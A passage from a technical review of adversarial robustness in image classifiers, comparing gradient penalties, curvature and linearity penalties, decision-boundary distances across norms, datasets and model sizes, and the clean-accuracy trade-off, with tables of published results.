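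log((1 + exp(βx)) / 2) / β

For large β this is close to ReLU, and for small β it is close to the straight line x/2. Each layer learns its own β, and a penalty pushes β down.

They compared this design with several alternatives, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. For adversarial training, they used three PGD steps at an l2 radius of 0.1. They measured accuracy under l2 PGD attacks at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, and all figures are averages over two training runs.

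| Training | Clean accuracy | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.42% | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 77.16% | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.20% | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 76.48% | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 77.29% | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
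| Adversarial | 76.96% | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

CURE shrinks the gradient exactly as much as the gradient penalty does, and networks trained with the two methods are almost equally robust. CURE's success is therefore weak evidence that lower curvature in particular makes networks robust.

Lowering the curvature to about a quarter without reducing the gradient raised accuracy by only two points. The median boundary distance, estimated by interpolation, rose from 0.097 to 0.104. The gradient penalty cut the gradient norm by a factor of 2.2 and raised the median to 0.198, about twice its original value, which is roughly what the linear formula c/‖g‖ predicts.

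The low-curvature network was unlikely to do much better. Even a perfectly linear loss with the standard network's average gradient norm of 19.7 would cross a gap of 0.69 within a distance of 0.035, well inside the attack radius. The low-curvature network's normalised curvature of 70 is also not very low for this attack, because it allows the gradient to change completely over a distance of about 0.014. These averages may not describe a typical image, but they suggest that curvature was not the main obstacle to robustness with gradients this large.

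Curvature matters once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at a radius of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. This fits the quadratic model, in which the gradient's contribution grows in proportion to the distance and curvature's grows with the square of the distance.

The adversarially trained network is the most robust at radii from 0.05 to 0.2, although its curvature is more than twice that of the network with both penalties. Its smaller gradient may explain this, or the network may have other advantages that these averages don't measure. The radii are small compared with the usual 0.5, and PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

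Srinivas and colleagues describe low curvature as necessary for robustness, and small gradients alone as insufficient. Suppose normalised curvature never exceeds C within a distance r of the image. They prove that the gradient can then grow by a factor of at most exp(rC), so with C = 2 it could grow 2.7-fold over a distance of 0.5. The loss can change by at most

r‖g‖ (1 + ½ rC exp(rC))

This upper bound guarantees that the loss changes little when the gradient and curvature are both small. Low curvature may not be necessary, because the loss can stay far below the bound even when curvature is high. For instance, rescaling the logits can raise normalised curvature without moving the boundary.

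### Penalising the gradient alone

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the gradient's role on ImageNet, using the Swin Transformer with a gradient penalty described earlier. Its training loss was

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the pixels before they enter the network. If the loss were linear, the strongest l-infinity attack would raise it by ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. Apart from its weights, the formula is therefore what adversarial training would minimise if the loss around each image were a straight slope.

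| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap grew from 0.4 points at the smallest radius to 4.5 at the largest, as expected if a first-order method neglects curvature. A larger weight on the gradient penalty narrowed the gap at the largest radius to 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. Training with the penalty took 63% as much time per batch as adversarial training.

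The gradient penalty reached 51.58% robust accuracy, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. From this ratio, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that small gradients account for 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. But the penalty also lowered curvature at the clean images about as much as adversarial training did, so the 92% reflects all the changes the penalty causes, not necessarily small gradients alone. As Srinivas and colleagues point out, gradients and curvature naturally overlap somewhat, because part of the loss Hessian depends on how steep the logits are.

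The same penalty failed in a ReLU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made versions of a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU and with SiLU, a similar smooth function that multiplies x by 1/(1 + exp(−x)). After three epochs of recovery training, they trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial examples.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
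|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

To reduce the penalty, training uses derivatives of the gradient with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, these derivatives don't account for the jumps in the gradient at the creases. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that gradient descent therefore isn't guaranteed to work. Since clean accuracy also collapsed, the result is stronger evidence that training is difficult than of what small gradients would do in a ReLU network. The difficulty may also depend on the strength of the penalty. The gradient penalty in the CIFAR-100 experiment worked well with a softplus at β = 1,000, which is almost identical to ReLU.

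A small gradient can also be a sign of gradient masking. A standard ResNet-50 kept 0.25% accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images under ten-step PGD. The l1 norm of its gradient averaged 0.03 on the images it still classified correctly, compared with 3,021 on the others. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero, so the tiny gradients had only stopped PGD from finding adversarial examples.

### Penalising departures from linearity

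Qin and colleagues penalised both the gradient and the local linearity error γ. For each training image they search for the perturbation δ that gives the largest error, then minimise

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ·∇ₓL(x)|

where λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. They compared this method with others using the same WideResNet-28-8, softplus activations and training schedule on CIFAR-10. The attack, at a radius of 8/255, targets every wrong class in turn and starts from 20 random points.

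| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 49.48% |
| Linearity penalty only (μ = 0) | 84.75% | 49.38% |
| Linearity and gradient penalties | 86.83% | 51.13% |

In this matched comparison, the full method beats adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. A larger network trained the same way had a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, and Croce and Hein measured 52.84% with AutoAttack. This network was the one exception to their finding that AutoAttack lowers published figures.

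The training recipe also affects robustness. A published CURE network had 80.76% clean accuracy and, under the same attack, 37.57% robust accuracy, almost eight points below the new version. Qin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to their learning-rate schedule. Differences in recipe could therefore explain part of the earlier gap between CURE and adversarial training, although CURE remains 3.4 points behind in the matched test.

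The linearity penalty works without a separate gradient penalty because a loss that is low at the image cannot be both steep and straight. Cross-entropy loss is never negative. Suppose the loss at the image is 0.1 and its slope predicts a rise of 0.5 for some perturbation. For the opposite perturbation, the straight line predicts −0.4, but the true loss is at least zero, so γ must be at least 0.4. In general,

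|δ·∇ₓL(x)| ≤ L(x) + γ

Combining this with the earlier bound on the change in loss gives

L(x + δ) ≤ 2L(x) + 2γ

If L(x) + γ is below about 0.35 (half of log 2), the correct class keeps a probability above one half, so no permitted perturbation can change the prediction. Qin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a quadratic approximation instead. The argument concerns the loss and not the logits, which can be linear while the loss curves sharply near the boundary.

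On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained with the linearity penalty alone had 41.3% robust accuracy at 4/255. Adding the gradient penalty raised this to 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. These figures come from only 1,000 images and a weaker attack that does not target each class. At 16/255, the full method reached 6.1%, no better than the 6.3% of a published adversarially trained network.

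This experiment tests cause and effect less cleanly than the gradient penalty does, because it still involves a search within the attack radius. If λ and μ were both 1, the training objective would be at least as large as the loss at the perturbation δ. Minimising it is therefore close to adversarial training at that point. But the two methods behave differently when the search is short. With two search steps, a network trained on the linearity penalty alone had 44.50% robust accuracy, compared with 0.00% for two-step adversarial training. With one step, the linearity penalty also failed, at 1.60%.

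### Similar loss curves, different robustness

Durgule argues against inferring robustness from geometry at all, partly because the two Fashion-MNIST networks described earlier have similar loss curves but robust accuracies almost 60 points apart. However, the curves use a radius of 0.1 and the accuracies use 0.2, so this result does not contradict a link between geometry and robustness at the same radius.

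The study's results on gradient direction are harder to reconcile with the idea that changed geometry produces the robustness. Durgule measured the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps. At the first step it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at a radius of 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was more robust. Robustness evidently does not require a stable gradient direction. One possible reason is that direction matters little where the gradient is very small, and the cosine does not measure the gradient's size.

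Durgule finds that the number of PGD steps before the prediction changes separates the networks better than the loss does. This is partly because the step count directly measures the attack's success. The separation at 0.1 can't be very large, because the shares of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack are 85% and 89% (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy).

The experiment used a network with two convolutional layers and a 20-step PGD attack, without AutoAttack. It is enough to show that an average loss curve can be misleading, but it is too small to outweigh the evidence from the interventions on CIFAR and ImageNet.

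### When flatness limits the change in loss

A related dispute concerns flatness with respect to the weights of the last layer. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, connect it to the input through the features φ, the activations that enter that layer. The logits are wφ, where w is the layer's weight matrix, so a change in φ has the same effect on the logits as a suitable change in w. If the loss is flat over w, it should also be flat over φ, and over the image too if φ changes slowly as the image changes. They measure the lack of flatness with

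κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ‖² Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)

and derive a limit on how much the loss can rise when the image moves a distance δ. The limit consists of a term proportional to κδ² and a term proportional to δ³.

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) makes κ very small whenever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Walter and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and recorded κ at each step. κ rose sharply near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. The adversarial examples ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

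Walter and colleagues also multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. With larger factors, the loss stayed flat over a longer distance and then rose abruptly. If that layer has no bias terms, this scaling changes no prediction, so the network that looks flatter has exactly the same adversarial examples. They conclude that flatness limits the change in loss near the image but cannot guarantee robustness farther away.

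Even the local limit omits the gradient term, as Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero on average over all training images, but the gradients for individual images usually are not zero there.

The counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the gradients of the three examples cancel. If x moves to 0.99, the loss for class 1 rises by 0.00232, almost entirely because of the slope. The published limit on this rise is 0.000011, which is more than 210 times too small.

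Opazo then measured the omitted curvature term in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images and moving each image's features along the loss gradient by a fraction of their length. The gradient term dominated for small moves. At 0.1%, the median gradient term was 10.6 times the curvature term, but at 1% the two were about equal.

A corrected limit for a change d in the features includes both terms:

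rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖‖g_φ‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

Here g_φ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The limit is valid for a move of any size, but it becomes looser as the move grows. It exceeds the true rise by about 4% for a move of 0.001% and is 38 times too large for a move of 1%. It also applies only to the features, so a guarantee about the image requires a proven limit on how quickly the features change as the image changes.

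### Which properties are necessary, sufficient or diagnostic

In principle, a network can be robust at an image where its loss has a large gradient and high curvature. For example, a loss of 0.1 + 0.001 sin(10⁶t) along a line has slopes of up to 1,000 and second derivatives of up to 10⁹, yet it never exceeds 0.101. In practice, a small gradient appears to be necessary, because in the experiments that report gradient norms, the networks with large gains in robustness all have much smaller gradients than their standard counterparts. A small gradient is also necessary in principle when the loss is nearly linear, because an l-infinity attack of size ε can then raise the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁.

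A low clean loss and a small linearity error throughout the attack radius are together sufficient for robustness. A search can underestimate the linearity error, though, so researchers still need a strong attack to check the result. A small gradient and low curvature at the clean image do not guarantee robustness, even together, because a confident network can have both while the boundary is close.

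Low curvature seems to help mainly by keeping a small gradient small as the image changes. Calling curvature alone the "driving effect" is therefore too strong, and the 92% figure overstates the importance of gradient size. How the gradient looks, how stable its direction is and how flat the loss is over the last layer are better treated as diagnostics. Edge-aligned training did improve robustness, but it may have done so by shrinking the loss gradient.

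It is still unclear what adversarial training adds beyond small gradients and low curvature at the clean images. The penalties that don't search for a worst perturbation all fell short of adversarial training, by 4.5 points in the main ImageNet comparison. A useful next experiment would match the gradient norms of several networks, vary only their linearity error across the full radius, and test them with AutoAttack.

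## How the changes vary with perturbation norm, dataset and model size

Most of the measurements so far come from networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, at one radius in one norm. The numbers can change a lot with a different norm, dataset or network, and part of that variation comes only from differences in units.

### Converting between norms

If each of an image's d colour values changes by ε, the perturbation has an l2 length of ε√d, the maximum within the l-infinity box of radius ε. An l2 ball of radius r contains every perturbation that changes each value by at most r/√d. The table applies both rules to some common training radii, with ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

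| Dataset | Values per image | l-infinity radius | Longest l2 perturbation in that box | l2 radius | Largest box inside that ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 3 | 2.0/255 |

The l-infinity radius for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR-10, yet it allows perturbations 3.5 times as long.

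These are extremes, and the damage a perturbation does also depends on the network. For a linear score with weights w, the worst perturbation in the box changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the worst in the ball by r‖w‖₂. These changes are equal when r/ε equals ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. On CIFAR-10 this ratio ranges from 1, with all the weight on a single colour value, to 55, with equal weight on all of them. It is about 44 if the weights are normally distributed.

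To first order, the usual perturbations of ℓ2 radius 0.5 and ℓ∞ radius 8/255 have equal worst-case effects when the ℓ1 norm of the network's input gradient is about 16 times its ℓ2 norm. A gradient spread evenly over about 250 colour values has this ratio. The ℓ∞ perturbation has the larger effect if the gradient is spread over more values, and the ℓ2 perturbation does if it is more concentrated. The ratio can differ between networks, so there is no fixed conversion between the two norms.

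Comparing l2 and l-infinity radii without converting them can lead to doubtful conclusions. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) compared a ResNet-50's internal activations for clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. In a network trained on l2 perturbations, their correlation was 0.98 after PGD with an l2 radius of 0.25, but only 0.75 after PGD with an l-infinity radius of 0.025. The paper concludes that l-infinity perturbations are much harder to resist. But an l-infinity radius of 0.025 allows an l2 length of up to 1.39, more than five times 0.25, so the difference may come from the size of the perturbations rather than the norm.

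### Training in one norm and measuring in another

Robustness within an l-infinity box guarantees very little l2 robustness. The largest l2 ball that fits inside a box of radius 8/255 also has radius 8/255, or 0.031, which is well below even a standard network's typical l2 distance to the decision boundary.

In practice the benefit across norms is much larger. Mickisch and colleagues trained networks on l-infinity PGD examples and measured larger l2 distances to the decision boundary on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They note that earlier studies suggested adversarial training transfers poorly between norms.

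Garaev and colleagues used DeepFool to measure CIFAR-10 networks trained in each norm.

| Training | ResNet-18, mean l2 distance | ResNet-50, mean l2 distance | ResNet-18, reported l-infinity distance | ResNet-50, reported l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.179 | 0.170 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| l2 | 0.659 | 1.373 | 0.082 | 0.162 |
| l-infinity | 0.102 | 1.180 | 0.014 | 0.303 |

Much of the benefit of adversarial training in one norm carries over to the other. For the ResNet-50, l-infinity training increased the l2 distance to the decision boundary about sevenfold, almost as much as the eightfold increase from l2 training. Under PGD attacks, each network was more accurate than the other in the norm it was trained on. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the l2-trained network kept 75% accuracy and the l-infinity-trained network kept 66%. At an l-infinity radius of 0.025, they kept 54%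 and 68%, respectively.

Paiton and colleagues seem to have used the same published standard and l2-trained ResNet-50s, so their results can be used to check the l2 distances for these networks. Their counts at different distances imply averages of roughly 0.12 for the standard network and 0.95 for the l2-trained one. DeepFool's averages are about 40% higher for both networks, so the ratio between the two networks' averages is almost the same.

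The l-infinity columns are less reliable. For the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50, the reported average distance is 0.303, yet five-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 5.2% at a radius of 0.25. The images it still classified correctly would need an average distance above 1, the full range of a colour value, to bring the overall average to 0.303. Garaev and colleagues probably ran the l2 version of DeepFool once and recorded the largest colour change in each perturbation. An l2 attack doesn't minimise that change, so the result can be far above the true l-infinity distance.

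Unusually, the l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 has a closer boundary than the standard network. Garaev and colleagues note that it still had 57% accuracy under l-infinity PGD, and they question how reliable such tests are. If the attack radius was the usual 8/255, a true accuracy of 57% would require an average boundary distance of at least 0.018. DeepFool found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.014, so PGD must have missed some at that radius.

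The l-infinity training also seems to have been weak. It lowered clean accuracy only from 95% to 94%, and the l2-trained ResNet-18 was more accurate even under the l-infinity attack, at 61%. This result is therefore poor evidence that l-infinity training brings the boundary closer.

MultiRobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks include l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations and changes of colour. The rankings do not take curvature or gradients into account.

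### Training at different radii

The median boundary distance after adversarial training is usually somewhat larger than the training radius. On CIFAR-10 it was about 0.84 for l2 training at radius 0.5, and about 10/255 for l-infinity training at 8/255. Durgule's results on Fashion-MNIST imply a median l-infinity distance of about 0.15 for training at 0.1, and more than 0.2 for training at 0.2.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training fails to lower the training loss at radii above about 0.35 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the task becomes impossible at 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image the same grey. The CIFAR-10 limit is far below 0.5, so it more likely comes from the difficulty of training. An extended training method succeeded at larger radii, and in one example it took an MNIST network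 from a radius of 0.3 to 0.4.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* suggests why training with large perturbation radii is difficult. Early in training, a large radius makes the gradients with respect to the weights small, which slows learning. Near the end, these gradients become large and scattered. Training loss was similar at every radius, so it does not explain why larger radii lead to sharper minima. These results concern the loss as a function of the weights, so they cannot show how the training radius affects curvature with respect to the image.

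The evidence on how training radius affects curvature over the image is indirect. Normalised curvature fell far less in the CIFAR-100 networks of Srinivas and colleagues, trained at an l2 radius of only 0.1, than in the ImageNet transformers of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, trained at 4/255. The larger radius may explain some of this difference, but the architecture and images also differ. Training one architecture at several radii and measuring normalised curvature at each would be a much better test.

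Larger radii may not make the input gradient look more like the image either. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, the resemblance peaked at an intermediate strength of robust training.

### Large distances on MNIST

Paiton and colleagues repeated their distance measurements on MNIST with 500 test images, 50 per digit, that all their networks classified correctly. Clean accuracy was 98.59% for the standard network and 98.56% for the adversarially trained one. At an l2 distance of 2, their accuracies were 1.77% and 68.99%. Adversarial training can therefore move the boundary a long way with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

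The table converts these accuracies into shares of images whose boundary lies farther away, as for CIFAR-10, in the nearest, third and fifth directions.

| l2 distance | Standard: nearest | Standard: third | Standard: fifth | Adversarially trained: nearest | Adversarially trained: third | Adversarially trained: fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 48.6% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
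| 4 | 0% | 0.2% | 15.3% | 0.6% | 28.4% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.2% | 25.1% |

The adversarially trained MNIST network has a median boundary distance of about 2.6, estimated by interpolation. This is three times the median for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, even though an MNIST image has only a quarter as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

The distance to the boundary also grows much faster from one direction to the next on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In the standard MNIST network, 98.2% of images have a boundary within a distance of 2 in the nearest direction, but only 15.3% do in the fifth. In the standard CIFAR-10 network, 98% have a boundary within 0.25 in the nearest direction, and 92% do in the fifth. The boundary is therefore close in many directions on CIFAR-10 but relatively close in only a few on MNIST.

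Limits on pixel values explain some of this contrast. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and black pixels can only get brighter while white ones can only get darker. If a linear classifier's weights have random signs, an attacker can use only about half of them on an image of purely black and white pixels. This reduces the l2 norm of the usable weights by a factor of √2 and halves their l1 norm. The distance to the nearest valid adversarial example is therefore about 1.4 times as large in l2, and twice as large in l-infinity, as without pixel limits.

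Both MNIST networks face the same pixel limits, so these limits do not explain why one has a more distant boundary, but they do make the distance hard to measure in many directions. The optimiser found fewer than 30 of the 50 directions for more than 95% of the MNIST images, but all 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. In the standard network, 90% of random combinations of six directions reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range.

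The published figures for later directions may also not be comparable. At a distance of 6, the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls from 54.54% in the ninth direction to 40.74% in the tenth. It should not fall, because each new direction should reach the boundary at the same distance as the one before or farther away. The figures probably cover different images, since the tenth excludes those for which the optimiser found no tenth direction.

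Paiton and colleagues found larger boundary curvatures on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST overall. We would expect this from distance alone, because enlarging a shape reduces its curvature. Among the adversarially trained networks, however, the MNIST network's boundary curved more within the adversarial directions than the CIFAR-10 network's, even though it was farther away. Relative to its distance, the MNIST boundary is therefore considerably less flat, so adversarial training does not produce the same boundary shape on every dataset.

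### Other image datasets

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature profiles on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The profiles are on the same scale because the images in both datasets have the same number of values. Loss curvature fell on both datasets, but the experiment can't show which one responds more, because it used only one network per dataset and twice as many epochs of fine-tuning for CIFAR-10.

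*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at the same l-infinity radius, 8/255. RobustBench lists the paper's best network for each dataset as a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The CIFAR-10 network has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy, while the CIFAR-100 network has 75.22% and 42.66%.

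Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy again gives an estimate of the share of correctly classified images for which the boundary lies beyond 8/255. This share is 76% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy is therefore lower on CIFAR-100 both because the network misclassifies more clean images and because the boundary is closer to many of the images it classifies correctly. The boundary may be closer because each image can be confused with 99 other classes instead of nine.

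### Architecture and size

Paiton and colleagues conclude from their results on ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 that the training method affects boundary distance and curvature more than architecture or clean accuracy does. The evidence supports this well for these two networks, but both are convolutional and belong to the same family.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared publicly available ImageNet networks, including two sizes of Swin Transformer, on 10,000 validation images. The gradient norm is the l1 norm of the loss gradient, averaged over all images and then separately over those on which ten-step PGD failed and those on which it succeeded. They ran AutoAttack with a radius of 4/255.

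| Network and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient norm, all images | Gradient norm, PGD failed | Gradient norm, PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.35% | 0.00% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B, standard | 84.84% | 0.00% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
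| Swin-L, standard | 86.13% | 0.00% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The adversarially trained models have smaller average gradients in all three architectures, by a factor of 53 in the ResNet-50, 104 in Swin-B and 71 in Swin-L. Their clean accuracy is also lower, by 12.4, 8.0 and 7.6 percentage points respectively.

These networks differ in more than size. The ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with ReLU units, and the Swin networks are transformers with smooth activations. Different research groups trained the adversarial versions of the two architectures, and each network's standard and adversarial versions also come from different sources. The Swin networks' smaller drop in clean accuracy could therefore be due to their architecture or training recipe.

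The two Swin networks are the closest match. With adversarial training, the larger network has 3.4 points more robust accuracy and a 10% smaller gradient than the smaller one. With standard training, its gradient is 38% smaller, so adversarial training shrinks the gradient by a smaller factor in the larger network.

The last two columns make the link between small gradients and resistance to attack look stronger than it is. The overall averages match the PGD accuracies only if the "succeeded" group includes images that the network misclassified before any attack. In the adversarially trained networks, these images make up more than half of that group. Misclassified images usually have a high loss and a large gradient, so part of the gap between the columns reflects errors that the network makes without an attack.

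### Robust accuracy as networks grow

RobustBench lists robust accuracies for more model sizes but no geometric measurements. The fairest comparisons are between networks from a single paper. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which used 1 million synthetic images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which used 100 million. It lists networks in order of increasing size. The share beyond 8/255 is again robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

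| Network | 1 million: clean | 1 million: robust | 1 million: share beyond 8/255 | 100 million: clean | 100 million: robust | 100 million: share beyond 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% | 67.8% | 87.35% | 58.50% | 67.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% | 69.5% | 87.50% | 63.38% | 72.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 72.5% | 88.74% | 66.10% | 74.5% |
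| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% | 73.0% | – | – | – |

Larger networks are more robust in both series, but with 1 million images the last increase in size raises robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Part of the gain in that series comes from classifying more clean images correctly. With 100 million images, clean accuracy hardly changes, so most of the gain must come from moving the boundary beyond 8/255 for more images.

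Training data can matter more than model size. For *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.87% with it, a gain of 8.7 points. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with extra data, 3.1 points below the larger network.

In April 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 led the l-infinity ranking for CIFAR-10 with 73.71% robust accuracy. A smaller WideResNet-82-8 from the same paper, with the same number of synthetic images, had 71.59%. The WideResNet-70-16 already mentioned led the ranking for CIFAR-100. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treated the Swin-L result in their table as the 2024 state of the art for ImageNet. These scores can't be used to rank the datasets by difficulty, because the ImageNet test uses a smaller l-infinity radius.

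Scores in the CIFAR-10 ranking also need checking with attacks adapted to the defense. MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a trained network's activations, raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. A version of the gradient attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced it to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse.

### Scaling laws without geometry

Recent research on scaling measures how often attacks succeed rather than the shape of the loss or boundary. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how much compute adversarial training needs as text classifiers grow. One experiment used Pythia language models trained to detect spam. Adversarial training had to reduce the success rate of GCG, a gradient-guided attack that replaces pieces of text, to 10% or less while keeping ordinary accuracy within two points of its starting value.

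To keep total compute similar, the smallest model received 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest five. No model of any size reached the target after training on a weaker attack that replaces text at random. Similarly, in the image experiments, training with too few PGD steps produced no robustness. The text experiments don't measure boundary distance or curvature, so they cannot show whether the geometry changes in the same way.

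*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a formula to image networks with up to about a billion parameters:

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in model size lowers the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The formula predicts a success rate of zero at around 35 billion parameters, so it cannot hold for much larger networks. The paper also finds that size seems to matter more than the training method, which appears to contradict Paiton and colleagues.

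The choice of attack probably explains this. The formula averages over random perturbations, masks, added objects, corrupted photographs and artistic versions of objects. None of these tests searches for the nearest decision boundary. The standard Swin-L has the highest clean accuracy in the ImageNet table, yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. A larger network may therefore be much more robust to random changes while its nearest boundary remains very close to the image.

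## Testing whether the changed geometry explains the loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training changes clean accuracy only by changing the labels a network gives to unaltered images. The drop equals the share of test images that only the standard network classifies correctly, minus the share that only the adversarially trained network does. For Paiton and colleagues' pair of ResNet-50 networks, the first share is between 4.4% and 9.2%.

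The geometric explanation is that adversarial training moves or flattens the boundary near some clean test images and leaves them on the wrong side. The measured changes in geometry don't establish this on their own, because a boundary can move a long way through a region that contains no test images.

### When moving or flattening a boundary costs accuracy

Suppose each image is just two numbers, so we can plot it on a plane. Class A images form a column at −2 on the horizontal axis, and class B images form a column at 2. A standard network puts a straight vertical boundary at −1.9, which is 0.1 from the class A images. Adversarial training with an l2 radius of 0.5 moves the boundary to 0, which is 2 from both classes. No image has changed sides, so clean accuracy is the same.

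The class B column could also contain a small group of class A images, with the nearest class B images 1.2 above and 1.2 below. To classify the group correctly, the network would need a narrow class A region that extends into the column. A boundary 0.6 from both classes would satisfy the radius of 0.5, but it would have to turn sharply around the group. A network that learns only gently curving boundaries would misclassify the group, and in that case flattening would cause the loss of accuracy.

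If the class B neighbours are only 0.8 away, the discs of radius 0.5 around the two classes overlap. No boundary can then be robust on both, however sharply it bends, and the trained model will tend to misclassify the smaller group. In this case the required distance causes the loss of clean accuracy.

Loss curvature and local linearity can affect clean accuracy only indirectly, because multiplying all the scores by ten changes both without changing any predicted label. But a penalty on either could lower accuracy by ruling out a function needed to classify some inputs correctly, such as one whose decision region has a narrow protrusion. Boundary distance, boundary curvature and local linearity therefore need separate tests.

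### Excess margin in particular directions

The best evidence for a geometric cause comes from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*. They examined how adversarial training changes the decision boundary and found an unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions, which they hold responsible for the lower accuracy. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, define the margin of an image x along a direction v of length 1 as

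m(x, v) = min |a| such that x + av lies on the boundary

The l2 boundary distance is the smallest such margin over all directions, so the margin in one direction can be needlessly large even when the boundary distance is small. For example, if a flat boundary lies 0.4 from an image, the margin is 0.4 straight towards the boundary and 0.8 in a direction 60 degrees from that. Excess margin is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that many images still have a boundary inside the training radius.

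Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli designed helper-based adversarial training, or HAT, to limit the excess. It extends TRADES with additional, wrongly labelled examples. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write its loss as

L(x, y) + β · KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + γ · L(x + 2δ, ỹ)

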